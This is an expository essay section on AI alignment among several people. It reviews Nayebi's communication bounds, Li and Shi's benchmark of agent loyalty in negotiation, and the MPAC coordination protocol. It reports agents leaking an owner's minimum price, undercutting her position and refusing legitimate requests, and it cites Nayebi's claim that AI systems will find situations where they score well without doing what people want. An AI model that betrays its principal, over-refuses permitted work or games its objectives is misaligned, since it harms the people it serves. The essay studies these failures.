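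The Habermas Machine measures agreement by people's approval of a text and some movement in their opinions. That may be enough for a citizens' assembly, but Ana, Ben and Carla could approve a balanced statement about the importance of deadlines and still not know when to meet.

### How much communication agreement takes

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which people and AI systems must reach nearly the same judgments. There are *N* agents, some human and some artificial, and *M* objectives. Each objective gives every possible situation a score between 0 and 1, such as a score for how harmful an answer is. The agents start with different beliefs and information, and they exchange messages about the scores they expect. They agree if, for every objective and every pair of agents, the two agents' expected scores differ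 by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ. With ε = 0.1, expected scores of 0.50 and 0.58 count as agreement.

Nayebi's first lower bound states that for some objectives and starting beliefs, any method of reaching agreement needs on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits of communication. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Going from three users and an assistant to seven users and an assistant therefore makes it four times as large.

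Two further bounds apply to narrower classes of methods. Let ν be the distance between the agents' starting beliefs. If the agents' beliefs must end up no further apart than a fixed fraction of ν, the last factor becomes ν + log(1/ε). Since ν is at most 1 in these results, this adds little when ε is small. The other bound assumes that agents first construct a common set of starting beliefs in a particular way, and that each bit changes the relative likelihood of two situations by at most a constant factor. The last factor is then Dν + log(1/ε), where D is the number of possible situations, so it can be very large for tasks with millions of possible situations.

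These bounds hold even for agents that are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and communicate without errors. Nayebi also shows that such agents can always agree after at most on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. He calculates that even two agents with limited computing power and a single objective might need more steps than there are atoms in the universe. But that figure is an upper limit for one procedure, so it doesn't show that two such agents need that many steps.

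A result about rare events is easier to apply. Agents that learn about each other's beliefs by sampling may need about a million samples to notice a difference of one part in a million. Nayebi concludes that AI systems will inevitably find rare situations where they can score well without doing what people want, and that human oversight should therefore concentrate on the most dangerous cases.

He also concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable and that people should first agree on a short list. The first bound doesn't support a conclusion this strong, since a hundred objectives take only a hundred times as much work as one. The work becomes prohibitive if the number of values is astronomically large, or if each task has a huge number of possible situations.

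Nayebi's agents disagree about what is likely, not about what they want. They all estimate the same function and report their expectations honestly, as the loan advisers did in O'Leary's model. If their interests conflicted, they might also lie. But a group can often decide without agreeing on such estimates, for example by a Clarke vote.

### A loyal agent for each person

Ana, Ben and Carla could each send their own assistant, as in the research of the 1990s, instead of sharing one. Each agent then has only one principal, but it has to talk to people or programs with different goals. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested whether language models can be loyal in this situation. Li works for Pine AI, a company that sells an agent for negotiating bills and handling complaints by phone.

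In one example, an agent sells a used car for an owner who is asking $15,000 and would accept $12,000, but doesn't want the buyer to know this. The buyer asks for the lowest acceptable price, and the agent reveals it. When the buyer then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of $11,500, the agent gives in and accepts, subject to a check with the owner. It also weakens her position by telling the buyer that she seems "pretty motivated".

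Li and Shi also count it as a failure when an agent puts a secret into a document it drafts, reveals the secrets of a third party such as a witness, or refuses its own principal's reasonable requests. They count these refusals so that an agent can't get a good score by refusing everything.

They compared 13 models on 36 tasks, each with three different sets of instructions. Nine models failed in at most 19.5% of cases, three failed in at least 53.6%, and GLM-4.6 was in between. The three worst models failed to do something legitimate in 67% of cases, compared with 14% for the nine best, but they leaked secrets in only 3% of cases, compared with 12%. On new tasks spread evenly over the six kinds of failure, the gap between the two groups was even wider, and GPT-5 failed 93% of the time.

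Li and Shi tried to improve the models with a seven-rule prompt and additional training. With both methods, models that leaked less also refused more, so one error only replaced the other. GPT-5.6 Sol's privacy and service scores in Yang and colleagues' tests show the same pattern. Using separate agents therefore doesn't remove the difficulty of deciding what to tell whom, although an agent can't leak what the other side never told it.

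A shared assistant has an advantage when both sides would gain from a deal. Suppose the buyer will pay up to $13,500 and the owner will accept as little as $12,000. An assistant that knew both limits could propose $12,750, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Two agents that each serve one side and hide its limit might never find a price. But if the owner expects the shared assistant to maximise that product, she can claim that her minimum is $13,000, and the proposal rises to $13,250. People therefore have a reason to mislead a shared assistant. They have less reason to mislead an agent of their own, because it would hide their limit from the other side.

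Separate agents also need a way to avoid interfering with each other, and Qian, Fang and Li (2026) propose a protocol for this in *MPAC*. Existing standards let an agent use software tools or delegate work to other agents, but they assume that one person or organisation is in charge. In the paper's example, Alice's agent is fixing a security bug in a shared program while Bob's agent is reorganising the same files. Neither engineer has authority over the other's agent, and one agent may silently overwrite the other's work.

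Under the protocol, each agent announces what it plans to change before it acts. A coordinating program checks the plans for overlaps and sends the affected agents a report listing each conflict's parties, type and severity. If the agents can't resolve a conflict, they can refer it to an arbiter, who may be human. Every decision is recorded with the name of the person responsible. The 1993 planner also had agents reveal parts of their plans as they went along, but it used a vote to choose between plans, while the new protocol leaves the choice to the parties or the arbiter.

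Qian and colleagues tested the protocol with three agents that reviewed code in different parts of a program. The total time was 27.4 seconds, down from 131.8 seconds when the agents worked one after another with a human in between. They attribute the gain to less waiting. Coordination time fell from 68.7 to 3.0 seconds, which accounts for about 66 of the 104 seconds saved. The rest seems to come from letting the agents think at the same time. The comparison is about speed, so it doesn't show whether the agents reached better or fairer decisions.

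If nobody resolves a conflict in time, the protocol freezes the disputed files so that no agent can make new changes to them. The freeze works like the conflict deal in Zlotkin and Rosenschein's bargaining model and has the same weakness: if Bob is happy with the files as they are, his agent can dispute Alice's plan and wait. An arbiter can end the freeze, but the principals have to accept the arbiter's authority. Alice and Bob probably have a manager who can decide. Three relatives planning a holiday, another of Qian and colleagues' examples, would have to agree on an arbiter before their agents began to argue.
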